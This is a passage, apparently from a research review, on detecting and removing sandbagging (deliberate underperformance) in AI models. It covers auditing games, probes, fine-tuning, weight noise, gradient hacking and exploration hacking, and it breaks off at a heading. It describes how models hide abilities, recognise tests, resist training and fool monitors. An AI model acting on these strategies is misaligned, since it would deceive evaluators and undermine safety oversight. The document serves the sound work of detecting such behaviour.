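An *activation probe* is a simple classifier that scores a model's internal activity, here for signs of deception. The blue team trained their probes on activity recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly raised across many tests. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password.

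The blue team saw the raised scores but did not trust them enough to accuse Cedar, because the probes seemed unreliable on other models. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives, a harmless habit that triggered the probes. Maple's scores also looked high, but no longer did when the researchers later compared them with a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe scores for deception were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was not.

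After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on examples of sandbagging, which did about as well as the deception probes. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into components that people can interpret. In both sandbagging models, they found components related to errors and hedging. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active component during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

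#### Training on a correct answer

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model on a single correct solution to a test problem it had found difficult, then measured how much its score on that test rose. On every test Cedar had been failing, its score rose above the level it reached with its password. This persuaded the blue team that Cedar was sandbagging. They ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking test, so they missed Oak.

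The researchers later trained Oak on one demonstration, which raised its hacking score by about 35 points. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain cannot be attributed to the training undoing sandbagging. One correct demonstration of the right task therefore restored both sandbaggers, because this kind of training supplies the answers from outside the model, as the next section explains.

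It also raised some benign models' scores. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging on that test. The reference model gained ten points on some reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The blue team may have added to these gains by keeping whichever stage of training gave the highest test score.

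Training on other tasks revealed hidden capabilities only in Cedar, which sandbagged broadly. After training on a single science demonstration, Cedar improved by 17 points at hacking and 41 at tic-tac-toe. Oak was also sandbagging, but training it on reasoning or coding did not improve its hacking. The blue team therefore lowered their probability that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49% and wrongly cleared it.

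Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. Refusals fell to almost nothing, but performance on most tests got worse. Earlier researchers had recovered hidden ability this way, often with training data much closer to the tests.

#### How much the game shows

The blue team's failure is good evidence that a few skilled people can miss sandbagging that someone deliberately built into a model. It doesn't establish a general detection rate, because there was one blue team and only ten models across the two games. Both sandbaggers in the final game came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and all the tests had clear right answers.

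Taylor and colleagues also trained the underperformance directly into their models, so the models did not need to reason about when or how to fail. A model that planned its sandbagging in writing might be easier to catch, but its capabilities might be harder to elicit because it could adapt to the attempt. The success of training as an elicitation method is therefore less certain to carry over to a model with its own reasons for failing.

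Results from after the game deserve less weight than those from during it, because by then the researchers knew which models were deliberately underperforming. The rules also favoured the probes, which read a model's internal activity, because the red team could not train a model specifically to defeat them.

The text-based audit that Soopal and colleagues tested, described earlier, also failed once the attackers had adapted to it.

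### Scores worse than guessing

Clinical neuropsychologists have long had to judge whether a patient is faking a memory problem. One method is to ask questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests that the patient knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice tests for AI models. If a model guesses at random on *n* questions, each with a probability *p* of being right, the chance that it gets *c* or fewer correct follows the binomial distribution:

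P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summed from x = 0 to x = c

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which *x* questions the model gets right. On a test of 500 questions with ten options each, *p* is 0.1, and a guessing model gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6.7. According to the formula, guessing would produce a score of 30 or lower only about once in a thousand tests.

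A model that knows every answer can avoid this test by being right one time in ten. Its scores will then follow the same distribution as those of a model that knows nothing. A sandbagging model usually doesn't need to score that low. The model in the earlier example passed as safe with a score of 47, far above chance on a ten-option test. Scores below chance are rare even among people who fake impairment, so clinicians combine several kinds of test.

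In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method in April on three small models (about 4 to 8 billion parameters). Each model was told to underperform deliberately, then answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. Because this gave twelve scores to check, Cacioli counted a score as below chance only if the probability of guessing one that low was under 0.01 ÷ 12, or about 0.0008. None of the twelve met this threshold. The lowest, Llama-3-8B's 15.6% on law, was above the 10% expected from guessing.

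Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform and gave the same answers as before. Both could avoid correct answers, though. When Qwen was told to pick the option least likely to be right, its economics score fell to 2.4%. Llama did follow the instruction to underperform, but mainly by favouring options in the middle of the list, choosing E or F for 58% of its answers.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, tested whether Llama was choosing answers by position. It moved each question's options to new letters without changing their content. When told to fail, Llama chose E for 51% of the original questions and 50% of the rearranged ones. It got 72% right when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A. Its honest score was 38%, so the instruction to fail improved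 its results on some questions.

An uneven spread of answers across letters could reveal some crude sandbagging that a below-chance test would miss. The evidence comes from one model following one explicit instruction, and the result was weaker for individual questions than for the overall spread. Llama kept the same letter after the rearrangement only 37% of the time, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as confirmation. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, since other kinds of pressure might make an honest model favour certain letters. A more capable model could evade the test by spreading its wrong answers evenly.

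### What outputs alone can show

There is a mathematical limit on every test that uses only a model's outputs. Suppose an evaluator asks a set of questions, records everything the model writes, and flags some possible records as sandbagging. Let P(x) be the probability that a sandbagging model produces the record *x*, and Q(x) the probability that a particular weaker but honest model does. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

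TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over every possible record

This equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of records. The records that a test flags are such a set. Its true-positive rate is the probability that P gives to that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that Q gives to it. It follows that

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

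Suppose a sandbagger answers each question correctly with probability 0.47 and the honest model with probability 0.50, and the evaluator records only whether each answer is right. The distance between the two models' results on one question is 0.03. A test that flags every wrong answer reaches this limit, because it flags the sandbagger 53% of the time and the honest model 50% of the time.

More questions help as long as some difference exists. If the answers are independent, the distance rises to about 0.24 with 100 questions and 0.66 with 1,000. But if a sandbagger imitates the honest model perfectly, the distance is zero however many questions the evaluator asks. Any test that flags 90% of such sandbaggers will also flag 90% of the honest models they imitate. Clever prompts and follow-up questions cannot change this if the imitation holds for them too. The same limit applies whether a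 person or an AI agent reads the transcripts. A model's written reasoning also counts as output, so a model that writes down its plan to fail is not a perfect imitator.

Cedar came close enough to this case to defeat the blue team's reading and prompting, though nobody showed that its imitation was perfect. Evaluators may still have reason to doubt a model's scores if, for instance, it cost far more to train than those scores would suggest. Their doubt would rest on what they knew about the training, because a perfect imitator's outputs would add no evidence. Such doubt can also be mistaken, as it was when Yew's apparent size made the blue team suspect it even though it was honest.

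Two models can give identical answers and still have different weights, so the limit does not apply in the same way to an evaluator who can inspect or change the weights. A probe reads the internal activity that produced the answers, which may differ even when the answers do not. Training changes the weights, which may make the answers differ too. Suppose a sandbagger and a weak honest model both score 30%. If training on a correct solution raises the sandbagger's score to 70% and the honest model's to 35%, the evaluator can see a difference that the original answers did not show.

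The inequality still applies to whatever the evaluator measures after the change. If honest models sometimes gain ten points and sandbaggers sometimes gain only ten, their gains overlap and some errors will remain, such as the false alarm on Baobab.

### Disturbing the weights

Testers with access to the weights can also add random noise to them. Deliberate failure may depend on a more fragile mechanism than the ability it hides, so a small disturbance could stop the deliberate failure and leave much of the ability intact. Most honest models should get worse with added noise. Tice and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024, finding that some random disturbances raised a sandbagging model's score.

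Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game. They measured an *improvement ratio*, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. It averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they were performing well. A model that scores 40% without noise would rise to 43.8% at the first ratio and 41.5% at the second.

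The difference was statistically significant on average, but it varied too much between tasks to identify sandbagging reliably. Noise typically doubled the score of models that the researchers had merely told to underperform. The ratio can also rise above 1 by luck, because it uses the best of several results. Estimating it well takes many runs at different noise levels, which is expensive when each run is a long hacking exercise.

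*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compared noise with a more targeted disturbance. The researchers instructed four models to answer general-knowledge questions correctly in one condition and gave them reasons to answer wrongly in the other. They then examined the models' attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They linked heads whose activity varied together across 400 questions, sorted the heads into groups, and counted the links within each group.

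The groups had fewer internal links when the models were sandbagging, in all sixteen combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. The smallest drop was 0.31 percentage points, only slightly more than the largest change from rewording the honest instruction (0.24). Switching off the heads that had lost the most links restored more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of heads at random, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were answering honestly.

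The researchers then trained small adjustments to those heads on correct answers. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's score while sandbagging from about 17% to 77%, while adding noise to all the weights raised it to 41%. On another model, GPT-OSS-20B, noise lowered the score slightly.

These results are stronger evidence for elicitation than for detection. To find the right heads, the researchers compared a model's activity when it was told to answer honestly with its activity when it was told to sandbag. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model can tell it to answer honestly but does not know whether it has complied. If the model sandbags under both instructions, the comparison may show little.

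Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked models without using the password to find the heads. Their method brought accuracy to about 52% on both, while ordinary fine-tuning reached between 18% and 39%. Five worked examples in the prompt did about as well or better, at 58% and 51%. In the auditing game, by contrast, prompting was unreliable and fine-tuning worked. The best way to expose hidden ability evidently depends on the model and how it came to hide that ability, which an evaluator usually won't know in advance.

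### How often models recognise tests

A model that sandbags only during evaluations must be able to recognise them. Recent figures on evaluation awareness come mostly from alignment tests, which examine what a model chooses to do, rather than capability tests, which measure what it can do. According to O'Brien, a model that recognises a test might hide an ability on a capability test or act more cooperative than it really is on an alignment test.

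AISI, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

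Anthropic used a narrower measure in its own alignment audit of Mythos 5.2. Its investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that they found such signs in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The two percentages for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, since a model can suspect a test without acting differently. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

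In an OpenAI study by Hsu and Arnesen, six models took an alignment test of whether they respected warnings, and the researchers compared the results with similar situations in real use. Infobae reports that references to being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones. The models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

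The models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for an attack. The test was still useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

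None of these percentages measure how often models recognise a dangerous-capability test or deliberately underperform on one. Apollo Research's experiment with GPT-5.5, described earlier, comes closer to doing so because the model had a reason to underperform and still answered correctly.

Some suspect newer models of deliberately underperforming, but there is little direct evidence. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for the two models, thezvi notes that Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and that results on some biology tests had fallen slightly. thezvi worries that sandbagging could be involved, but a small decline could have many causes. OpenAI still rated both models "High" for biological and chemical capability.

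A model's ability to recognise a capability test may, on its own, be weak evidence of deliberate underperformance, because many of these tests are easy to recognise. Few real users ask a model to answer hundreds of ten-option exam questions or find a hidden string on a practice server. A more informative experiment would give a model equally difficult tasks, some presented as tests and others as ordinary work, and compare its scores.

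## Removing underperformance by training on correct answers

Training can remove sandbagging that nobody has detected, because evaluators supply the correct answers themselves. In the auditing game, training on one correct demonstration of the right task restored the performance of both sandbagging models, including the one that the blue team had cleared.

### How a correct answer weakens a feigned failure

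On an ordinary test the model writes its own answer, so it can write a wrong one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the evaluator provides both a question *x* and a correct answer *y*. The training software computes the probability the model gives to *y*, token by token, and converts it into a *loss*, a measure of error:

L = −ln p, where p is the probability of *y* given *x*

The loss is about 3.0 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, and about 0.1 if it gives it 90%. The software then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient descent.

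A simplified model shows how this affects sandbagging. Suppose the model holds back with probability *s*. It gives the correct answer with probability *c* when it tries and *w* when it holds back. Then

p = (1 − s)c + sw

dL/ds = (c − w) ÷ p

A sandbagging model does better when it tries, so *c* is larger than *w* and the second expression is positive. Holding back more therefore increases the loss, so each update lowers *s*. If *s* is 0.95, *c* is 0.8 and *w* is 0.1, the probability of a correct answer is 13.5%. Reducing *s* to 0.05 raises it to 76.5%, although the model has learned nothing new about the task.

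A model that foresees the training cannot protect its sandbagging by foresight alone, because the loss depends on the evaluator's text, not on the model's own attempts. In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer expects that a few examples will often be enough to remove the sandbagging. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn, like "do not refuse", and developers can remove refusals with very few examples.

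### The model must also sandbag during training

Clymer's argument for this kind of elicitation depends on two conditions. First, a model that would sandbag on the test tasks must also be likely to sandbag on the training tasks. Second, training must remove the sandbagging that occurs on those tasks, which requires a training signal that penalises underperformance and updates that respond to the penalty.

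In the earlier example of ten dangerous tasks, the model sandbags only on the collusion task, so the first condition fails whenever the developer holds out that task. If the developer splits the tasks in half at random, the chance of this is 50%.

A random split is more reassuring when there are many tasks of each kind. If ten out of 100 tasks involved collusion, splitting the tasks in half at random would leave all ten out of training only about once in 1,700 tries. Developers rarely have that many dangerous tasks, so Clymer advises them to ask directly whether the model might sandbag in training. In the auditing game, Oak's sandbagging on hacking similarly survived training that covered only other kinds of tasks.

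Developers sometimes keep training and test tasks separate because training on tasks like the test's can teach the model a skill it lacked. Clymer suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appeared in a prompt. A high score after such training would overstate what the model could do before. When a developer is claiming that a model lacks a capability, overstating its ability is the safer error because it leads to unnecessary safeguards. If the tasks are kept separate, the model could sandbag only on the test.

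Even identical tasks may not satisfy the condition. Clymer cites an argument by the researcher Fabien Roger that a model might recognise text it did not write. During training, it could then predict the evaluator's solutions as accurately as it can, but sandbag when it writes its own answers on the test. To counter this, developers could insert human text into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model cannot predict who wrote the next words. Roger's argument is theoretical, but a related failure has appeared in experiments with models that could tell training from deployment.

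### What password-locked models showed

The first systematic evidence came from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters, training them to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password, and then tried to restore the hidden performance without it. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

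On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while MMLU required a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution carries more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

Training on one group of problems also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked each group with a different password. But training on problems outside the locked range was not very effective, which fits Clymer's first condition.

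The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often fell well short of their own performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a safety evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

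A lock added by brief fine-tuning may be easy to undo, so the researchers trained some tiny models, with 18 million parameters, to be locked from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock, which was still not many examples.

Later work suggests that a password lock behaves like a simple switch. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) adjusted the internal activity of eleven locked models along a few directions, without changing their weights. In the model they examined most closely, performance stayed low until the adjustment passed a threshold, then rose sharply. Across all eleven models, the method restored 94% to 101% of the difference between locked and unlocked scores, about as much as fine-tuning. But finding the directions required examples of each model behaving honestly, which an evaluator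 of an unfamiliar model may not have.

If a model developed sandbagging for its own reasons, the behaviour might be more complicated than a switch. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their training may have kept the hidden skill unusually prominent in the model and so easier to bring back. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* similarly warns that model organisms may be "shallow", and proposes practising on deeply ingrained habits that models already have.

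Fine-tuning also doesn't always work well on password-locked models. It did poorly in the experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues described earlier. Those experiments used MMLU questions, and Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of examples for that kind of task.

### Training with a weaker supervisor

Demonstrations are hardest to obtain when the model is more capable than any available supervisor. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training could still remove sandbagging in that situation. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* gives the experiment's details and figures.

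A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to sandbag when its system prompt told it to. The model then gave plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. The red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the model and could prepare it for that training. This rule was meant to keep the results conservative.

The blue team had to recover the model's full performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, and competitive programming. For supervision it had GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers called "weak", and Llama-3.1-8B, which they called "very weak". It also had ten example answers verified as correct.

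| Training | Source of supervision | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| SFT | Llama-3.1-8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| SFT | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL | A weaker model's judgement | Nearly always failed, with almost no gains on mathematics |
| RL | Ten verified answers | Failed |
| SFT, then RL | A weaker model, including Llama-3.1-8B | 88–99% |

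The Decoder defines these percentages as the share of true capability that training recovered. This could mean either the model's final score divided by its full score, or the share of the hidden part of the score that training restored. For the model in the first section's example, the first measure is 86% and the second is 80%. The two measures are closer when the sandbagging score is near zero.

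Reinforcement learning (RL) alone failed for different reasons depending on the supervision. When a weaker model judged the answers, the sandbagger learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing. This raised its reward but not its accuracy, a problem known as *reward hacking*. With only ten verified answers, it rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce, an example of exploration hacking.

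Supervised fine-tuning first disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly, even when many of the supervisor's answers were poor. The model then made genuine attempts during reinforcement learning, so training could strengthen the good ones. Using both methods also worked on a version of the model that had already learned to deceive its supervisor.

Training on ten correct answers worked almost as well as the whole two-stage procedure. An evaluator who can obtain a few verified solutions may therefore need little else against this kind of sandbagger. The two-stage procedure is most useful when nobody can produce such solutions.

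Some of the recovery may have occurred because training made the model worse at following instructions. In *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, researchers told a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to sandbag on olympiad mathematics and then trained it on other tasks. Its mathematics performance recovered, but mainly because the training had damaged its ability to follow any system prompt, including the one telling it to sandbag. The same effect might explain part of Ryd and colleagues' result, since their model also sandbagged in response to a system prompt. This effect would not restore the performance of a model that underperformed for its own reasons rather than because of an instruction.

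### When the model can tell training from deployment

The red team could also give its model clues about whether it was in training or deployment. The model could then answer well during training, when sandbagging would be penalized, and return to wrong answers afterwards. With Llama-3.1-8B as the supervisor, recovery with the two-stage method fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science.

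In Clymer's terms, the first condition had failed, because the model no longer sandbagged where training could correct it. In some runs, supervised fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then brought part of it back, as the model learned to answer correctly in training while remaining able to sandbag in deployment.

This is the most serious failure that researchers have observed, although the red team built the behaviour in. According to Ryd and colleagues, the approach depends critically on making training indistinguishable from deployment. The system settings, prompt format and background information would all have to match, and models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this harder. If a capability test follows the training and the model can tell that the test has begun, it can also sandbag there, even though it answered every training question well.

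### When nobody can write a good demonstration

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger considers fine-tuning a safe way to test capabilities if the training and test tasks come from the same distribution and the evaluator has a strong reason to rule out gradient hacking. Clymer worries more about ordinary failures, starting with demonstrations worse than what the model can do.

If the supplied answers are mediocre, training rewards mediocre answers. The training signal then doesn't penalise underperformance, as it must, and a model may do well in training without revealing its best. The experiments show a mild version of this problem, since Llama-3.1-8B's answers recovered only 40% on mathematics. Evaluators can partly compensate by spending more time. Clymer points out that a person can spend a week preparing an answer that an AI agent would produce in five minutes.

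That advantage shrinks as models improve. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Few people could write demonstrations that match the best work of a model at that level.

A correct human solution can also be a poor example to train on if the model works differently. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might lose the benefit of that habit. Clymer describes hidden communication as a harder case, because there are many ways to conceal a message and people may not guess which ones suit a model best.

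Greenblatt and colleagues saw a related effect in their password-locked models. When they trained a model on reference explanations of coding mistakes, it never reached the quality it showed with the password, probably because it could not imitate the references well. Training on demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had originally learned to copy restored almost all of its performance, but an evaluator of a real sandbagger would not have those demonstrations.

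Training on correct answers is also harder when models reason at length before answering, because the supplied answer may not match the model's reasoning. In the gpt-oss-20b experiments, one method let the model write its own reasoning and then trained it on an answer from GPT-4.1-nano. On one programming problem, the model planned to build a table of prime numbers, but GPT-4.1-nano's program took a different approach. Training on such mismatched pairs made the model worse at mathematics even when it was not sandbagging. Removing the mismatched examples prevented most of the damage, but that requires reasoning that people can read.

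*An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that leaving the reasoning blank during training worked better. But this makes training obviously different from testing, because the model reasons only in the test. A model could use that difference to decide when to sandbag, though the researchers did not manage to build one that did so robustly.

Researchers have observed model organisms still underperforming after training on weak or ill-fitting demonstrations, but it remains a conjecture that a real model has hidden a dangerous ability this way. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* predicts that developers could easily train a model to stop sandbagging in some domains but would have little hope of preventing it in others.

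### Long tasks and rare failures

Some abilities may appear only over long periods. Clymer imagines a model that keeps updating an internal memory as it works. Its developer trains it on tasks lasting days, and it generalises to be able to keep learning for a month. Training it directly on month-long tasks might not work, because the usual methods for training such memory systems have trouble with very long sequences. The model could then hide an ability that its developer has no practical way to train. The main experiments with sandbagging models do not test this conjecture. Ryd and colleagues used short, single-step tasks.

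Rare sandbagging could also survive for the simpler reason that it barely raises the average loss. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 tasks, and the model sandbags on two of them by giving the correct answer a probability of 5% when it could give 90%. Those two failures raise the average loss by less than 0.006. Training might leave them in place, because a difference that small is easily lost among ordinary variations in the loss. Missing two tasks out of 1,000 would also hardly affect an average score, but it could matter a great deal if success on either one would be enough to cause serious harm.

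Clymer describes this as a possible failure, and nobody has shown it in a real model. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the most dangerous tasks more weight in training, if it knows which tasks those are. Sandbagging so narrowly may also look suspicious, because the model would fail at a few tasks while succeeding at similar ones.

### Whether a model could interfere with its own learning

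Gradient hacking would be the most direct way for a model to defeat supervised fine-tuning. In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger argues that the model could do this without controlling the whole training process. Gradient descent depends only on the effect of small changes, so the model would only need to create a "ridge", a region of high loss that steers updates away from what it wants to protect. The built-in check described earlier, which makes the model fail when its aims shift, would create such a ridge.

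*Thoughts on gradient hacking* explains why a sharp version of the check would probably not hold. Suppose training is increasing some trait, and the model fails completely once the trait passes a set level. Below that level, increasing the trait still lowers the loss, so the updates keep pushing the trait up until one step takes it past the level. The model then fails, the next updates push the trait back down, and this repeats until something else changes. Because failing raises the loss, the updates also push towards weakening the check itself.

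*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, takes the stronger view that, under supervised learning on tasks from a single distribution, gradient hacking is extremely hard, and probably impossible if gradient descent works ideally. This view rests partly on failed attempts to build toy examples by hand, and the author acknowledges that these failures might only show a lack of ingenuity.

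*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* says there is no evidence that a model has ever gradient-hacked supervised fine-tuning. The post therefore looks at *tamper resistance*, a similar problem that researchers have studied, in which developers try to make a model's safety training hard to remove. One method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, checks whether the safe behaviour survives, and adjusts the original weights to make that behaviour more likely to survive.

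Developers who try to make models resist tampering can see and change every weight, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo their work. A gradient hacker could influence training only through its outputs and internal activity. If people with much greater control cannot make a behaviour permanent, a model of roughly human ability should find it hard too. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* acknowledges that the comparison is weaker if current tamper-resistance methods are poor, or if a model begins protecting itself earlier in training than those methods do.

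Finke and colleagues have since used the same method to protect sandbagging. Their model looked for security flaws in code and withheld those that a weaker overseer would probably miss. When asked, it reported none of these flaws, but it still identified them in its hidden reasoning about as often as the honest original model, which reported 71% of them.

The researchers then trained the model on ordinary chat unrelated to security. After 64 updates it reported 3% of the hard flaws, compared with 31% for a password-locked model after the same training. The sandbagging model reported at most 14% after 384 updates, but 40% after 512, by which point it had stopped sandbagging. Further training damaged its abilities generally.

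Training on the security task itself worked much faster. After only two updates on the weaker overseer's answers, the password-locked model reported 61% of the hard flaws and the hardened model reported 8%. The hardened model's resistance broke down soon afterwards. This result is evidence against relying on a small, fixed amount of training, because a developer or malicious trainer can prepare a model to withstand it. It does not show that a model could prepare itself this way, because Finke and colleagues knew which elicitation methods to expect and trained the model's weights against several of them.

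To test whether a model can resist training, Balesni and colleagues propose giving it detailed instructions to resist fine-tuning and measuring whether it succeeds, though it could sandbag this test too. They suggest testing instead for abilities that should emerge earlier, such as evading probes of its internal activity and reasoning at length without writing anything down. Once a model is very good at both, they know of no evaluation that could rule out gradient hacking. Clymer suggests precautions that would not require detecting it, such as adding noise to the model or training only parts of it, but it is unknown whether these would work.

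## When a model avoids the behaviour that reinforcement learning would reward

Supervised fine-tuning needs correct answers, but people may be unable to write them for some dangerous abilities. Reinforcement learning (RL) only needs a person or program that can recognise success. An evaluator who doesn't know how to break into a server can still check whether the model broke in.

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* gives another reason to use RL. The text that models produce when they reason at length is too expensive to get from any source except another such model. RL also avoids the problem, described earlier, of human solutions that do not suit the model. *Resisting RL Elicitation of Biosecurity Capabilities*, by Braun, Jang and colleagues, describes developers using RL to estimate worst-case harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

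Reinforcement learning can reinforce only behaviour that the model tries. Redwood Research imagines a model that discovered an unknown flaw in Linux while learning from its code. A developer then rewards the model for breaking into a Linux machine. If the model reliably avoids using the flaw, the training will not elicit its knowledge of the flaw.

### When a group of attempts carries a signal

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), now a popular way to train reasoning models. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and each attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ. The software then calculates the attempt's *advantage*:

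Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards in such a group cause no update. The same happens if all eight succeed.

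If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the share of groups of eight that carry a signal is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Groups of eight that carry a signal | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 20% | 83% | 10 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 1,000,000 |

Beliaev (2026) says in *Max Out GRPO Signal* that the signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed. Beliaev calls the other extreme the "dead zone", where a developer spends compute on attempts that teach the model nothing. Larger groups do not reduce the compute needed to get a signal. With 64 attempts per group, about 6% of groups would carry a signal at a success rate of 0.1%, but each group would take eight times as much compute as a group of 8.

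This is a serious problem for any standard written as a compute budget. A budget of 100,000 attempts yields about 10,400 useful groups from a model that succeeds 20% of the time, and about 100 from one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. The developer complies with the standard in both cases. A sandbagging model that can make its successes ten times rarer can cancel out a tenfold increase in the budget.

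A rule could require developers to report how many groups of attempts at the same problem had mixed rewards. That number would show how much of the training budget could have taught the model anything, but a low number would not prove sandbagging, because honest models also get stuck. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics training set, and it solved fewer than half of the problems even once. Rewarding more varied output made training unstable without making more of the hard problems solvable. Adding easier problems did not help either, because the model mostly improved on those.

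A high number of useful updates would not prove that training had worked. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts on which a model was slow to improve. On 35 of them, the model received at least as many useful updates as it did on the average learnable prompt.

### A definition and five requirements

Braun and colleagues presented early experiments on exploration hacking at a 2025 workshop. A larger version of the same team followed in April 2026 with a fuller study, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues). They define exploration hacking as a model strategically altering its exploration (the range of attempts it makes) during RL to influence the outcome of training.

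Their formal definition starts from the attempts that the developer hopes the trained model will make. For a prompt *x*, they call this set T*(x). A model is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

1. On a non-negligible part of the training prompts, it almost never produces an attempt in T*(x).
2. It has the ability to produce one. Either it often does so on another prompt with a similar meaning, or a model with nearly the same weights often does so on *x* itself.

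These conditions leave out motive, so a model that fails because of a leftover habit of refusing could also meet them. The second condition depends on how "nearly the same" is defined. If the permitted distance is too large, an honest model that could learn the skill with a little training would count as hiding it. Jang and colleagues present the two tests of ability as heuristics and invite better ones.

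An exploration hacker could let its score rise and then stop below the capability threshold, rather than keep its reward flat. If the model in the first section's example climbed from 35 to 47 and levelled off, its developer might think the training had succeeded and reached the model's limit. The model would also pass a plateau standard.

Jang and colleagues list five requirements for exploration hacking, each building on the last. The model must recognise that it is in RL training and that its scores will shape its later behaviour. It must be inclined to think strategically about this, and able to work out an effective plan, such as which answers to avoid. It must then act on the plan consistently. Finally, its behaviour must persist through training and change the result in the way it intended.

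### Which models RL restored

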